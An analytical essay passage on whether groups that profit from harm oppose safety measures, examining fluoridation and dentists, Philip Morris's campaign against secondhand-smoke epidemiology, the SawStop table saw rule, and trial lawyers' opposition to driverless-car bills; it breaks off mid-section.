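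Ho and Neidell (2009), in *Equilibrium Effects of Public Goods*, studied how fluoridation affected the dental trade, using the fact that American communities adopted it at different times. They calculated the share of each county's population with fluoridated water from 1974 to 1992 and compared it with census counts of dental practices and their employees. Counties that fluoridate may differ from others in other ways, such as spending more on public health, so they used doctors in the same counties as a comparison, because fluoride should not affect the demand for doctors.

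The method is called difference in differences. Suppose that dental practices grow by 4% in a county that fluoridates, and doctors' practices by 10%. In a county that does not fluoridate, both grow by 10%. The estimated effect of fluoridation is then:

*(4 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −6 percentage points*

The actual model also adjusts for incomes, population, age, employment and public spending. It still assumes that nothing else changed the number of dentists relative to doctors when counties fluoridated.

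| Effect of going from 0% to 100% fluoridated | Change | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Dental practices per 1,000 people | −0.026 | −9% |
| Dental employees per 1,000 people | −0.50 | −37% |
| Employees per practice | −1.2 | nearly −25% |

An average county of 100,000 people has about 30 practices and 136 jobs, of which full fluoridation would remove between two and three practices and 50 jobs. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in practices is about 4% to 13%. The figure for jobs is less certain than its small statistical error suggests, because employment counts were missing for about 30% of the observations and Ho and Neidell estimated them from size categories and neighbouring years. They also had to extrapolate to full fluoridation, since the share of Americans with fluoridated water rose only from 45% to 53% over the whole period. They estimate that this increase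 reduced the number of practices by between 0.6% and 0.7% and the number of staff by between 2% and 3%.

The number of dental practices in a county rose when neighbouring counties fluoridated their water, which suggests that some dentists moved to places where people still had more cavities. The proportion of general dentists also fell relative to specialists such as orthodontists, whose work does not depend on decay. These responses are evidence that fluoridation worked, because dentists would have had no reason to leave fluoridated areas if their patients needed as many fillings as before, and many patients did not know whether their water contained fluoride.

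Dentists nevertheless support fluoridation. Ho and Neidell noted this in 2009, citing the American Dental Association, and found it interesting given the consequences for the industry. The association still held that position in 2025, when it opposed Utah's ban on fluoridation, the first by any state.

Ho and Neidell did not test why dentists support a measure that reduces their work, but their data suggest that dentists could easily absorb the loss. The number of dental employees per person more than doubled between 1974 and 1992, so fluoridation slowed the growth of a trade that was expanding anyway. Routine visits also did not fall. In a 1999 survey, people in fluoridated areas were about one percentage point more likely to have had their teeth cleaned in the past year, a difference that could be due to chance. Dentists whose patients have fewer cavities still earn money from cleaning,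 checking and straightening teeth.

Professional values may matter as well. Dentists train to prevent decay as well as treat it, and an association that opposed prevention would lose the public's trust. An association's support also doesn't reveal what each member thinks. But dentists had a measurable loss and a respected national organisation that could have fought fluoridation, and they used it to promote fluoridation instead, so harm-linked revenue is not sufficient to produce resistance.

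### States and the tobacco settlement

Under the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the largest American cigarette companies make annual payments to 46 states, partly to compensate them for the cost of treating smokers. The payments have no end date and fall when cigarette sales fall. When smokers switch to e-cigarettes, which deliver nicotine without burning tobacco, states lose cigarette tax and can also lose settlement money.

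Like a cigarette company's own revenue, this income depends on sales rather than on illness, so it is only loosely harm-linked. States also save money when people stop smoking, because they help pay for Medicaid. The full calculation for one smoker who switches is:

*change in state finances = medical costs avoided + e-cigarette tax − settlement payment lost − cigarette tax lost*

The losses come within a year or so, but many of the medical savings come decades later, and the state shares them with the federal government. A state treasurer balancing this year's budget may reasonably see the switch as a loss even if the state eventually gains.

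A state could ban e-cigarette flavours to protect its revenue from the cigarette settlement, but it could also do so because teenagers use e-cigarettes or because the long-term risks are uncertain. Strict rules on e-cigarettes are therefore not evidence that a state acted to protect its revenue.

The payment formula is evidence only of a motive, but differences between states make a better test possible. Some states sold investors the rights to part of their future payments, so the investors bear much of the loss when cigarette sales fall. If settlement money drives policy, states that kept their payments should restrict e-cigarettes more than similar states that sold them. The comparison would have to account for why a state sold, since a state that was short of cash might also be more eager to tax e-cigarettes. It would also have to separate rules that push smokers back to cigarettes from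 rules that mainly keep teenagers from starting.

### When a financial loss turns into opposition

The wreckers and the dentists both stood to lose work from a public safety measure that someone else provided. They differed most clearly in what else they could do for a living.

| Group | Other ways to earn | How the loss would arrive | Who could adopt the measure without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamian wreckers | Few, and worse paid | Suddenly, at one visible site | The British government |
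| Allen's insurer | Other customers | As one discount, with more to follow | Mill owners, by forming a mutual |
| Dentists | Cleaning, orthodontics, moving to another county | Over decades, in a growing trade | Local governments and water suppliers |
| US states | Other taxes | Over years, as smokers switch | Smokers, unless the state restricts e-cigarettes |

Resistance seems more likely when a group depends on one source of income, expects to lose it soon and can blame a particular project. A lighthouse meets all three conditions, while fluoridation meets almost none, since dentists cannot identify which fillings it prevented. Good alternatives can lead a threatened group to support the measure, especially if doing so also improves its reputation.

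Whether resistance succeeds depends on who controls the decision. Hope Town's residents could refuse water to the builders but could not stop Britain from sending more. Allen's insurer could refuse a discount, but its customers were free to insure one another. A state government is in a stronger position because it has a financial interest in cigarette sales and writes the rules for the competing product.

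These explanations fit the cases partly because they were devised after the cases were known. Wreckers and dentists also lived in different centuries and differed in wealth, education and legal status. Any of these differences might explain their behaviour equally well, and comparing only two groups cannot show which one mattered.

The cases are also unrepresentative. People remember the story of villagers sinking boats to stop a lighthouse, and tourist websites repeat it. A village that accepted its lighthouse without complaint leaves no such story, so searching for examples of resistance makes it look more common than it was. Dentists are on the list because they are a surprising exception, which biases it in the other direction.

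Even a random sample of this size would reveal very little. If we count the wreckers and Allen's insurer as resisting and the dentists as not resisting, and leave out the states because their motives are unclear, the resistance rate is two out of three, or 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99%. To estimate how often harm-linked revenue leads to resistance, a researcher would need to select safety measures by a fixed rule, such as every safety device that US regulators required over 50 years, before looking at how anyone responded to them. The researcher would then identify who lost income from each measure and record whether they opposed it, supported it or did nothing.

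## Setting a standard of proof too high to meet: tobacco and secondhand smoke

A company that wants to delay a safety measure can refuse to cooperate with it, as Hope Town's residents reportedly did, or it can dispute the evidence that people need protection. Disputing evidence normally requires other evidence, such as a study with a different result. It is easier to change the standard of proof, which is the amount and kind of evidence people require before they accept a claim. If regulators accept a company's proposal to ignore every study of a certain kind, the company wins the argument without doing any research, and new studies of that kind will be ignored too.

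In the 1990s, the cigarette company Philip Morris tried to set a standard of proof too high for the evidence on secondhand smoke to meet. The 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and the states made millions of the companies' internal documents public. Ong and Glantz used such documents to reconstruct the campaign in *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”* (2001).

Tobacco companies earned money by selling a harmful product, not from each injury it caused, so their revenue was not harm-linked. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen, which strengthened the case for banning smoking indoors. Such bans reduce sales because people who can't smoke at work buy fewer cigarettes. A 1993 Philip Morris budget presentation put the profit lost to smoking restrictions that year at $40 million, according to *Tobacco's Secondhand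 Science of Smoke-Filled Rooms* on SourceWatch, a wiki critical of corporate lobbying. The case illustrates a method of contesting evidence, but it does not show that harm-linked revenue causes resistance.

### Relative risk and the threshold of two

The relative risk of an exposure is the risk of disease among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. In an invented example, lung cancer develops in 100 of 100,000 non-smokers married to non-smokers and in 120 of 100,000 non-smokers married to smokers. The relative risk is 120 ÷ 100, or 1.2.

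Philip Morris wanted policymakers to disregard any relative risk below 2. The relative risk from secondhand smoke is about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, according to *The Science for Profit Model*, an analysis of how corporations influence science. For smokers, the relative risk of lung cancer is about 20. The threshold would therefore have kept the evidence on smokers and excluded nearly all of the evidence on secondhand smoke.

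A small relative risk can still mean many deaths if the disease is common or many people are exposed. The baseline risks and populations below are invented.

| Exposure and disease | Cases per 100,000 unexposed people | Relative risk | People exposed | Additional cases | Under the threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondhand smoke, lung cancer | 100 | 1.2 | 10 million | 2,000 | Ignored |
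| Secondhand smoke, heart disease | 2,000 | 1.3 | 10 million | 60,000 | Ignored |
| Factory solvent, rare tumour | 10 | 3 | 10,000 | 2 | Accepted |

More data cannot raise a true relative risk of 1.2 above the threshold of 2. With 100,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around 1.2 runs from about 0.92 to 1.57, so chance could explain the whole difference. With ten million in each group, it runs from 1.17 to 1.23, which rules out chance, but the threshold still excludes the study. The larger study would satisfy a demand for statistical significance, just as more miles can satisfy some demands for further testing of driverless cars. The studies most likely to pass the threshold are small ones that overestimate the risk by chance. With only 10,000 people in each group, about one study in seven would find a relative risk of 2 or more.

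There is nevertheless a good reason to be suspicious of small relative risks. Suppose that secondhand smoke were harmless but a poor diet doubled the risk of lung cancer, and that half of the people married to smokers ate badly, compared with a fifth of everyone else. The relative risk for smokers' spouses would be:

*(1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.2) = 1.25*

Diet would then be a confounder, something that accompanies the exposure and separately causes the disease. Diet could produce a relative risk of 2 in this way only if every smoker's spouse ate badly and nobody else did. A large relative risk is therefore much harder to attribute to a confounder than a small one.

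Researchers can deal with this problem by measuring diet and comparing people who eat similarly, and by looking at other kinds of evidence. Francis, Shea and Samet point out in *Challenging the epidemiologic evidence on passive smoking* that expert reviews also relied on what scientists knew about active smoking and the contents of the smoke. Non-smokers breathe in much smaller doses of the same carcinogens, so one would expect a small increase in risk.

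### The campaign in Philip Morris's documents

Philip Morris campaigned for the new standards through The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC) rather than under its own name. It hired public relations firms to help form the coalition, which was meant to look like a grassroots organisation of scientists and policymakers, according to *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* from the University of California, San Francisco, where Ong and Glantz did the research. In its newsletter, TASSC offered federal and state governments five principles as a "yardstick" for judging the science behind public policy.

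The company also recruited other industries, which had interests of their own. Their involvement disguised the company's role, because a coalition that discussed many pollutants looked less like a defence of cigarettes. Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that tobacco companies worked with the chemical, petroleum, plastics and chlorine industries to develop their criticisms of risk assessment, and that the Chemical Manufacturers Association drafted the first version of the "good epidemiology practices".

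In March 1994 Philip Morris's corporate affairs department asked company scientists to evaluate the first version of the chemical industry's criteria. One of them, Tom Borelli, replied that the draft "lacks teeth" and would not help the company on secondhand smoke, according to a memo quoted in SourceWatch's *GEP (Doc Index)*. But he liked the idea of the company setting standards itself, and wrote that it would be "good offensive strategy" for its consultants to try to fix epidemiology instead of always criticising it.

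Between 1994 and 2000, seminars on good epidemiology practices took place in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China. They appeared independent and involved other industries and issues, but Ong and Glantz found that Philip Morris was connected to every one. Europe mattered most because it initially had fewer restrictions on smoking, and because the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, was running a large study of secondhand smoke there. IARC published the results in 1998. Lung cancer risk was 16% higher among non-smokers married to smokers and 17% higher among those exposed at work, which are relative risks of 1.16 and 1.17, and a threshold of 2 would have ruled out both.

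By then the company had given up on getting the threshold accepted. In April 1998 Ted Sanders, one of its scientists in Switzerland, recounted the project's history in a memo to a colleague, reproduced in SourceWatch's *GEP (SGDoc 1998)*. Corporate affairs had loved the project at first because it expected the code to ignore relative risks below 2. Sanders wrote that no epidemiological organisation would agree to that, and that even corporate affairs now realised it. Meanwhile, a consortium in France led by a Dow Chemical epidemiologist had written a code that Sanders considered excellent. The project had cost about $300,000 in 1997.

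Sanders opposed the project, arguing that if epidemiologists adopted a fixed code, studies that followed it would be harder to dispute. The project's supporters seem to have missed this. A company that wants to be free to reject unwelcome results should not want a clear standard, because other people can meet it.

This memo is better evidence of the company's intentions than any public statement, because Sanders was writing to a colleague and had little reason to invent an embarrassing motive. The campaign achieved less than its planners wanted. Bero reports that Ong and Glantz found that the European Union had adopted no resolution on good epidemiology practices by late 2000.

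British American Tobacco had studied the campaigns of its rival Philip Morris and tried a related approach. It wanted European law to require "structured risk assessment", which its managers believed would rule out smoking restrictions based on health risks. It worked through a Brussels think tank because advisers had warned that a campaign with known tobacco links would probably fail. The company blacked out the relevant passages before releasing the documents, so it remains unclear exactly which rules it had in mind.

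### Good criteria and selective use

Epidemiologists should control for confounders, describe their methods and measure exposure carefully, and a code that recommends these practices is not wrong just because Philip Morris paid for it. Ong and Glantz acknowledge that every practising scientist wants rigour, but they object to companies manipulating the standards to serve their own interests.

Suspicion of small relative risks had a respectable history. Francis and colleagues trace one version of it to a chapter in an IARC monograph warning that relative risks below 2 may easily reflect some unnoticed bias. Ernst Wynder, who did pioneering research on the harms of smoking and later received tobacco money, thought it reasonable to call anything under 3 weak. These were reasons to examine a result more closely, but Philip Morris wanted a rule that would let policymakers dismiss it without examining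 it further.

A criterion can be unsound in what it requires of a study, or it can be sound but applied selectively. Anyone can judge what it requires without knowing who proposed it. The threshold of 2 is unsound because it excludes true findings however good the research is. A requirement to control for diet is sound, but a company can still abuse it by raising it only against studies that threaten sales.

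Philip Morris helped to promote two American laws that applied standards of openness and accuracy selectively. One, passed in 1998, let the public request the data behind federally funded research. The other, the Data Quality Act, required federal agencies to set standards for the information they publish. Openness and accuracy are reasonable requirements, and outsiders need data to check a study, but Bero objects that the laws covered government-funded data and not industry-funded data. A tobacco company could therefore obtain and reanalyse a university's results while keeping its own secret.

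The same question can come from someone with no apparent wish to block a conclusion. In a March 2005 transcript posted by the California Air Resources Board (2020), Friedman, a member of the state's scientific review panel, asked whether something else could explain an overall relative risk of 1.26 for breast cancer. Friedman had already asked the report's authors to pay more attention to the strength of the association, and they had done so. In June the panel approved an updated report, which concluded that secondhand smoke causes breast cancer in younger, premenopausal women.

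### Reversing the result

One test of whether people apply a criterion fairly is whether they would apply it to evidence pointing the other way. Suppose IARC had found 16% less lung cancer among smokers' spouses, a relative risk of 0.84. Nobody can know whether Philip Morris would have urged governments to ignore the study because the effect was too small, but the industry's reactions to real evidence provide a partial answer.

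Reason's *A Whiff of Risk* (1998), an article sceptical of the dangers of secondhand smoke, quotes British American Tobacco as concluding from the IARC study that the risk was "either non-existent or too small to be measured at any meaningful level". As the article notes, the increases in risk the study found were not statistically significant, but they were consistent with earlier studies. A study too imprecise to establish a 16% increase cannot rule one out either.

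Court testimony is more direct evidence. Francis and colleagues reviewed 38 depositions and testimonies from seven expert witnesses for tobacco companies in American lawsuits of the 1990s. One witness, Bradley, told a court that an association between smoke and disease does not imply causation, but that without an association "there can be no causation". Under this rule, epidemiological studies could show that secondhand smoke doesn't cause disease, but never that it does. Bradley's second claim is also wrong, because a small study can miss a real effect and a confounder can hide one.

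Other witnesses blamed diet. Carchman, a Philip Morris scientist, testified that women who live with smokers eat less fruit and more fatty meat, and that these habits contribute to lung cancer. Carchman also classed relative risks below 2 as "weak to marginal". The evidence about diet also came from epidemiology, but no witness asked whether it met this threshold in the testimony Francis and colleagues quote. The threshold varied too. One witness said a relative risk must exceed 2, while another called anything below "2 or 3" meaningless.

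A rule can pass this test and still favour one side. The website junkscience.com, which had tobacco industry support, advised readers to ignore relative risks between 0.5 and 2. That range treats harm and benefit alike, since halving a risk is the inverse of doubling it. But if nobody may count the evidence in either direction, smoking in restaurants remains legal. A fair assessment must also consider who benefits when the evidence is ruled insufficient.

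The test applies equally to opponents of the tobacco industry. Critics accused the EPA of lowering its usual standard by using a 90% confidence interval instead of a 95% one, which makes it easier to call an increase statistically significant. SourceWatch's *Risk Assessment* replies that health researchers often use 90% intervals, and that the stricter interval guards against the possibility that smoke protects people from lung cancer, which few would expect. This defence is reasonable if the agency would accept the same interval in a study that cleared a product, but poor if it chose the interval after seeing that the stricter one didn't give the result it wanted.

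Researchers have also accused anti-tobacco activists of distorting science. *Warning* (Phillips, 2007) describes a journal's call for papers about political threats to epidemiology. The editors expected complaints about industry or government, but every submission was about anti-tobacco activists. A few voluntary submissions cannot show which kind of pressure is more common, but activists can also want a particular result.

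We learn something about a critic who fails the test, but the criticism may still be correct. Samet, one of the three researchers who reviewed the testimony, had himself raised methodological concerns in early reviews of the evidence on secondhand smoke. He and his colleagues concede that industry-funded critics arguably forced scientists to check that evidence more thoroughly. The tobacco industry supplied 71% of the critiques submitted to the advisers who reviewed the EPA's risk assessment, and Bero acknowledges that some were valid and improved the final report. Answering so many critiques probably also delayed the report.

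## When the inventor also stands to gain: the table saw dispute

Philip Morris had money at stake when it opposed smoking bans. In an American dispute over table saws from 2003 to 2025, the people asking for a safety rule also had money at stake, because they owned patents on the technology that saw makers would have needed in order to comply.

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a physicist, patent attorney and amateur woodworker, invented a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. His company, SawStop, first tried to license the brake to established saw makers and then sold its own saws.

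### How the brake works and whom it could help

The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly conducts electricity, but the human body does, so a finger that touches the blade changes the signal. The change releases a spring that drives an aluminium block into the spinning teeth. The block stops the blade, and the blade's momentum swings it below the table, typically less than 5 milliseconds after the saw detects the touch. The user usually gets only a nick. The owner then has to buy a new brake cartridge and often a new blade. Aluminium and very wet wood also conduct electricity, so the user must switch the system off to cut them.

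In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that regulates household products, proposed requiring a system of this kind on every new table saw. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017), an estimated 33,400 people went to emergency departments with table saw injuries in 2015. About 30,800 (92%) had touched the blade, and 4,700 of those had an amputation, nearly always of a finger or part of one.

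CPSC estimated these numbers from a sample of about 100 hospitals, which recorded 642 blade injuries that year. The 95% confidence interval for the national total is 25,400 to 36,200. The 92% also depends on a judgment. Hospital notes often don't describe the accident, so CPSC staff counted cuts, fractures, amputations and torn wounds below the elbow as blade injuries unless the notes recorded another cause. For 2017 this method gave 31,300 blade injuries, whereas a special study that investigated individual cases gave 26,500. The 2015 figure may therefore be somewhat too high, but the blades were still injuring tens of thousands of people a year.

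### Why the saw makers turned the brake down

SawStop showed a prototype at a trade show in August 2000 and asked for a royalty of about 8% of a saw's wholesale price. Most of what we know about the negotiations comes from an antitrust complaint that SawStop filed in 2014. *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, summarises the complaint. The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true.

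According to SawStop, Ryobi agreed in January 2002 to pay 3% at first and more later, then stopped answering after SawStop asked it to correct a small ambiguity in the contract. Black & Decker offered 1% if SawStop took on liability for various risks. SawStop alleged that the makers had met in October 2001 and agreed that either all of them would adopt the brake or none would.

Liability gave the saw makers a reason to act together. If one company sold saws with brakes, a customer who lost a finger on another company's saw could argue in court that the saw was defective because it had no brake. As long as nobody sold saws with brakes, every maker could reply that the brake was impractical. The makers also had engineering doubts. Nobody had tested the brake in the marketplace, and SawStop itself estimated that fitting it to all table saws could take until 2008. Woodworking Network's *CPSC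 drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that most companies also thought the brake was too expensive and feared lawsuits if it failed.

A saw maker, like a cigarette company, earns money from sales and not from injuries, so its revenue is not harm-linked. Fewer injuries might have saved the makers legal costs. Table saws probably brought in less than 1% of revenue at each of the five largest diversified makers. SawStop's revenue, like an airbag maker's, depended more on accidents than theirs did. People bought its saws because they feared injuring their fingers, and each time a brake fired, the owner needed a replacement cartridge costing about $95.

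The appeals court allowed the boycott claim to proceed but warned that SawStop might not be able to prove it. In 2018 the same court ended the case because SawStop had sued too late, according to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018). No court decided whether the boycott took place.

### How a voluntary standard can forestall a mandatory one

After the licensing talks failed, Gass tried to make the brake compulsory. In December 2002 he asked Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which writes widely used voluntary safety standards for electrical products, to require it on all table saws. UL's table saw panel rejected the proposal, and in April 2003 Gass and his partners petitioned CPSC for a mandatory rule.

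When an industry already has a voluntary standard for a danger, American law lets CPSC issue its own rule only if the agency finds that the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk adequately or that most companies are unlikely to follow it. The people who write a voluntary standard can therefore prevent a mandatory one by requiring a cheaper measure that works well enough.

In 2007 UL changed its standard to require a new kind of blade guard on all saws from January 2010. The traditional guard was a hood attached to a metal plate behind the blade, which helped stop the wood from jamming and flying back at the user. Some cuts are impossible with the hood on, and a user who removed it lost the plate as well. The new modular guard comes off separately, so the plate can stay in place. *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the Power Tool Institute, the saw makers' trade association,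 argues that the new standard works and that the law therefore requires CPSC to rely on it.

SawStop claimed that the saw makers had conspired to manipulate UL's standards, but the Fourth Circuit dismissed the claim as implausible. The makers could improve their guards in good faith and still benefit from the resulting legal protection.

UL later voted twice on requiring a system that limits injuries after someone touches the blade. The proposal lost 14 to 7 in 2015 and 12 to 5 in 2016. CPSC's *Table Saw Update 2019* (2019) attributes the defeats partly to the industry, which objected to the requirement and thought it was not developed enough. UL supported the technology and still published a test method for it in 2017.

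SawStop had given the makers another reason to vote no. Under UL's patent policy, a company whose patents are essential to a standard normally promises to license them on reasonable terms, but the policy does not bind companies outside the standards process. In 2014 UL asked SawStop which of its patents were essential, and the company declined to say, according to the Power Tool Institute. A maker that voted for the requirement would have been agreeing to depend on a competitor without knowing what it would charge.

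### Did the new blade guards already work?

CPSC's commissioners voted to grant the petition in July 2006, but the commission lost its quorum four days later. It formally began work on a rule in October 2011 and published the proposal in May 2017, after a 3-to-2 vote. Under the proposal, a saw would pass if it cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into an artificial finger approaching the blade at one metre per second. Makers could use any mechanism that achieved this.

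To justify the rule, the agency had to show that modular guards were not enough, but its special study of injuries in 2017 suggested that the guards were very effective.

| | Traditional guard | Modular guard |
|---|---|---|
| Saws in use | about 3 million | 3.9 million |
| Emergency-treated blade injuries in 2017 | 17,800 | 3,200 |
| Injuries per 10,000 saws | 60.8 | 8.2 |

Investigators could not identify the guard in another 5,200 cases. Even if all of these involved modular guards, the injury rate for saws with modular guards would rise only to about 21.5 per 10,000, roughly a third of the rate for the older saws.

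This result threatened the economic case for the brake. New saws already had modular guards, so if the guards prevented most injuries, a brake would have few left to prevent. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a revised proposal, puts the benefit of a brake at $3,153 over the life of a bench saw, the cheapest and most common type, and the cost at $338 to $1,210. At the special study's injury rate for modular guards, the benefit would be about $700 to $850, and the brake might not be worth its cost.

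If modular guards cut the risk sevenfold, blade injuries should have roughly halved by 2017, when more than half of all saws had one. But CPSC's national estimates fell only from 33,000 in 2009 to 31,300 in 2017. In 2019 the agency's staff called the data conflicting and acknowledged that they could not explain the discrepancy.

Differences between users might explain part of the conflict. If careful people replaced their old saws first, the new saws would be involved in few injuries and the old ones in many, while the national total stayed the same. CPSC suggested that buyers of the new saws might have been more safety-conscious. But this alone could explain a sevenfold difference only if those buyers were far more careful than other users.

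CPSC concluded that the voluntary standard had not been effective because it found no statistically significant trend in injuries. The data don't establish this, since the trend test was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Blade injuries fell 11%, from an average of about 34,000 a year in 2004–2009 to 30,300 in 2010–2018. The Power Tool Institute calculates a similar drop of 9.3% between 2002–2006 and 2016–2021 and attributes it to modular guards. The data don't establish that cause either, since injuries had already fallen from 36,300 in 2004 to 31,100 in 2007, the year the first modular guards went on sale.

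CPSC also pointed out that injured people had removed both kinds of guard about equally often. The guard was off in 22 of 25 cases with modular guards and in 91 of 102 cases with traditional ones. These figures cover only people who were injured. If a guard prevents injuries whenever it is on, nearly everyone who gets hurt will have taken it off, even if most other owners leave it in place.

In 2019 the commission's staff recommended surveying uninjured owners about how they used their saws, along with a new study of injuries. The staff wrote that advancing any rule would require information on how well the guards worked. The survey would have cost at least $1 million. The 2023 proposal, which the commissioners approved 3 to 1, relied on three more years of hospital data instead.

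It estimated that the rule would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. This estimate includes the value of preventing every blade injury, although the same document assumes that brakes would prevent only 90% of the harm. Applying the 90% figure reduces the net benefits to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. That is still a very large benefit if the guards do little, but the estimate is misleading if they work as well as the special study suggested.

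### What SawStop stood to gain

A mandatory rule would have forced SawStop's competitors to license its technology, design a system that avoided about 100 patents, or stop selling table saws in the United States. CPSC staff estimated that patent holders could collect $30 million to $35 million a year in royalties. Gass also contributed more than $40,000 to California legislators' campaigns, according to Woodworking Network, while seeking a similar state law that did not pass.

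SawStop's treatment of Bosch is harder to explain by concern for safety alone. In 2016 Bosch began selling a saw that also detected a finger electrically but used a small explosive charge to push the blade below the table. This left the blade intact, and each cartridge worked twice, so a false alarm cost the owner less. In CPSC's tests the Bosch saw cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres into the artificial finger and SawStop's cut 1.5 to 2.8, so both passed easily.

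SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found that Bosch had infringed two of its patents. In January 2017, less than four months before CPSC published its proposal, the trade commission barred Bosch from importing and selling the saw. SawStop was keeping the only competing saw with finger detection off the American market while asking the government to make the feature compulsory. Patent owners are entitled to block infringing products, and inventors might not invest in safety devices without that protection. SawStop licensed the disputed patents to Bosch in 2018, on terms the companies did not disclose. Bosch was still not selling a saw with finger detection in the United States when CPSC revised its proposal in 2023.

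By then SawStop belonged to TTS Tooltechnic Systems, a German toolmaker. In February 2024 its chief executive, Matt Howard, offered the public free use of one important patent if the rule took effect, and told the commissioners that SawStop was not a "gatekeeper". In May the company sued Felder, an equipment maker whose system CPSC had cited as evidence that competitors could develop alternatives. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) responded that SawStop was very much a gatekeeper and noted that the lawsuit involved three patents other than the one on offer.

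Their charge is well supported. CPSC could hardly count on Felder to compete while SawStop was suing the company, though the lawsuit does not prove that Felder copied anything or that nobody can design around the patents. The agency cannot license patents or control prices. Its best leverage was to withhold the rule until SawStop committed to reasonable terms for every patent that competitors would need.

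### The withdrawal, and which claims hold up

On August 20, 2025, Feldman, by then CPSC's acting chairman, announced that the agency would drop the rule, and criticised regulations that reduce consumer choice or favour foreign competitors. The formal notice in the Federal Register (2025) followed on September 29. The only reason it gives is that the commission no longer intends to issue a final rule. It makes no finding about guards, brakes or injuries, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the injury figures were wrong.

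CPSC's own tests give good support to SawStop's central claim that its brake prevents serious injuries. The company also reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. The Power Tool Institute replies that people touch the blade of a SawStop saw nearly five times as often as the blade of an ordinary saw, because they trust the brake and stop using the guard. This comparison may be unfair, since a light touch fires SawStop's brake but may go unrecorded on an ordinary saw.

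Even if blade contacts are five times as common on SawStop saws, the brake still results in far fewer severe injuries. In the 2017 study, 10.7% of blade injuries were amputations, so 1,000 injuries on ordinary saws would include about 107 amputations. The corresponding 5,000 contacts on SawStop saws would probably cause about two severe injuries at most, since having none in 7,000 activations suggests a true rate below 1 in 2,300. This assumes that SawStop heard about the bad outcomes, but an owner who lost a finger might have called a lawyer instead.

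The institute's weakest claim is its estimate of 74 blade injuries for all bench saws. It extrapolates this from only 25 injuries reported over six years to its members, who make more than half of these saws. But most people who cut themselves go to a hospital and have no reason to notify the manufacturer. The special study found 25 injuries on saws with modular guards in one year, in a sample of about 100 hospitals.

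The institute's argument about price is stronger. CPSC itself expected the cheapest bench saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17% to 50%. In 2012, SawStop estimated that the additional parts would cost about $58 per saw, but its cheapest saw cost $900 in 2023. Neither figure shows what a brake would cost in a competitive market, because the $58 leaves out redesign and new factory tooling, and the $900 is the price of a product with almost no competition.

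Organisations that neither made saws nor owned the patents also disagreed about the rule. The National Consumers League's *Fact sheet about table saws* supports it. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) calls it overly broad and too expensive. The office, a federal body that represents small businesses, suggested letting makers sell saws without the brake as long as they also offered one with it. Better data could show how many fingers a brake saves on a saw that already has a modular guard, but regulators would still have to decide whether someone who wants a $150 saw for occasional use should have to pay $400.

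## Who opposes driverless cars, and what their motives prove

Both sides of the table saw dispute accused each other of acting for money, but only laboratory tests showed that the brakes worked. In July 2026 several American commentators made the same kind of accusation about driverless cars. They blamed trial lawyers, who represent injured people in court, for obstructing a technology that saves lives.

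The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* that trial lawyers earn a huge amount from ordinary car accidents and that their trade group, the American Association for Justice, has lobbied against driverless-car legislation for nearly a decade. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, called the industry that profits from injuries the biggest obstacle to the spread of safer cars. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* dismissed the objections that lawyers, unions and insurers raised to earlier federal bills as "bad-faith arguments".

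Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. Injury lawyers earn money from crashes, so safer cars would cost them income.
2. The lawyers' association lobbies against driverless-car bills.
3. The reasons it gives in public are a pretext for protecting that income.
4. Legislators should therefore discount its opposition.

A lawyer can have a financial motive and still be right, and can oppose a bill on driverless cars without opposing the cars themselves. We therefore need separate evidence for what the lawyer opposes, what the motive is, and whether the objection is wrong.

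### What lawyers would lose

Injury lawyers' income from crashes is clearly linked to harm, but Tabarrok's figure overstates how much they earn. The $180 billion to $220 billion he cites is what American car insurers pay out each year, and lawyers receive only part of it. Blincoe and colleagues put the legal and court costs of all crashes in 2019 at $16.7 billion, less than a tenth as much.

The effect of driverless cars on lawyers' revenue from crash cases depends on the number of injuries and the value of each remaining case. *Driven to Safety* (2017), a report by the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, said that robot cars could prevent 90% of crashes. The association also expected the remaining cases to change. Someone hurt by a careless driver claims against that driver's insurance, but someone hurt by a driverless car may have to prove that the product was defective.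 This is complex and expensive, and the association warned that only people with traumatic injuries would find it worthwhile. It suggested strict liability as an eventual remedy, under which a manufacturer pays for any crash its car causes and the victim need not prove negligence.

A hypothetical example separates the two effects. Lawyers in a city handle 1,000 injury claims a year and earn $6,000 on each after costs. Driverless cars then replace every human driver and prevent 80% of the injuries.

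| | Injury claims | Cases lawyers take | Margin per case | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1,000 | 1,000 | $6,000 | $6.0 million |
| Driverless cars, strict liability | 200 | 200 | $6,000 | $1.2 million |
| Driverless cars, victim must prove a defect | 200 | 10 | $50,000 | $0.5 million |

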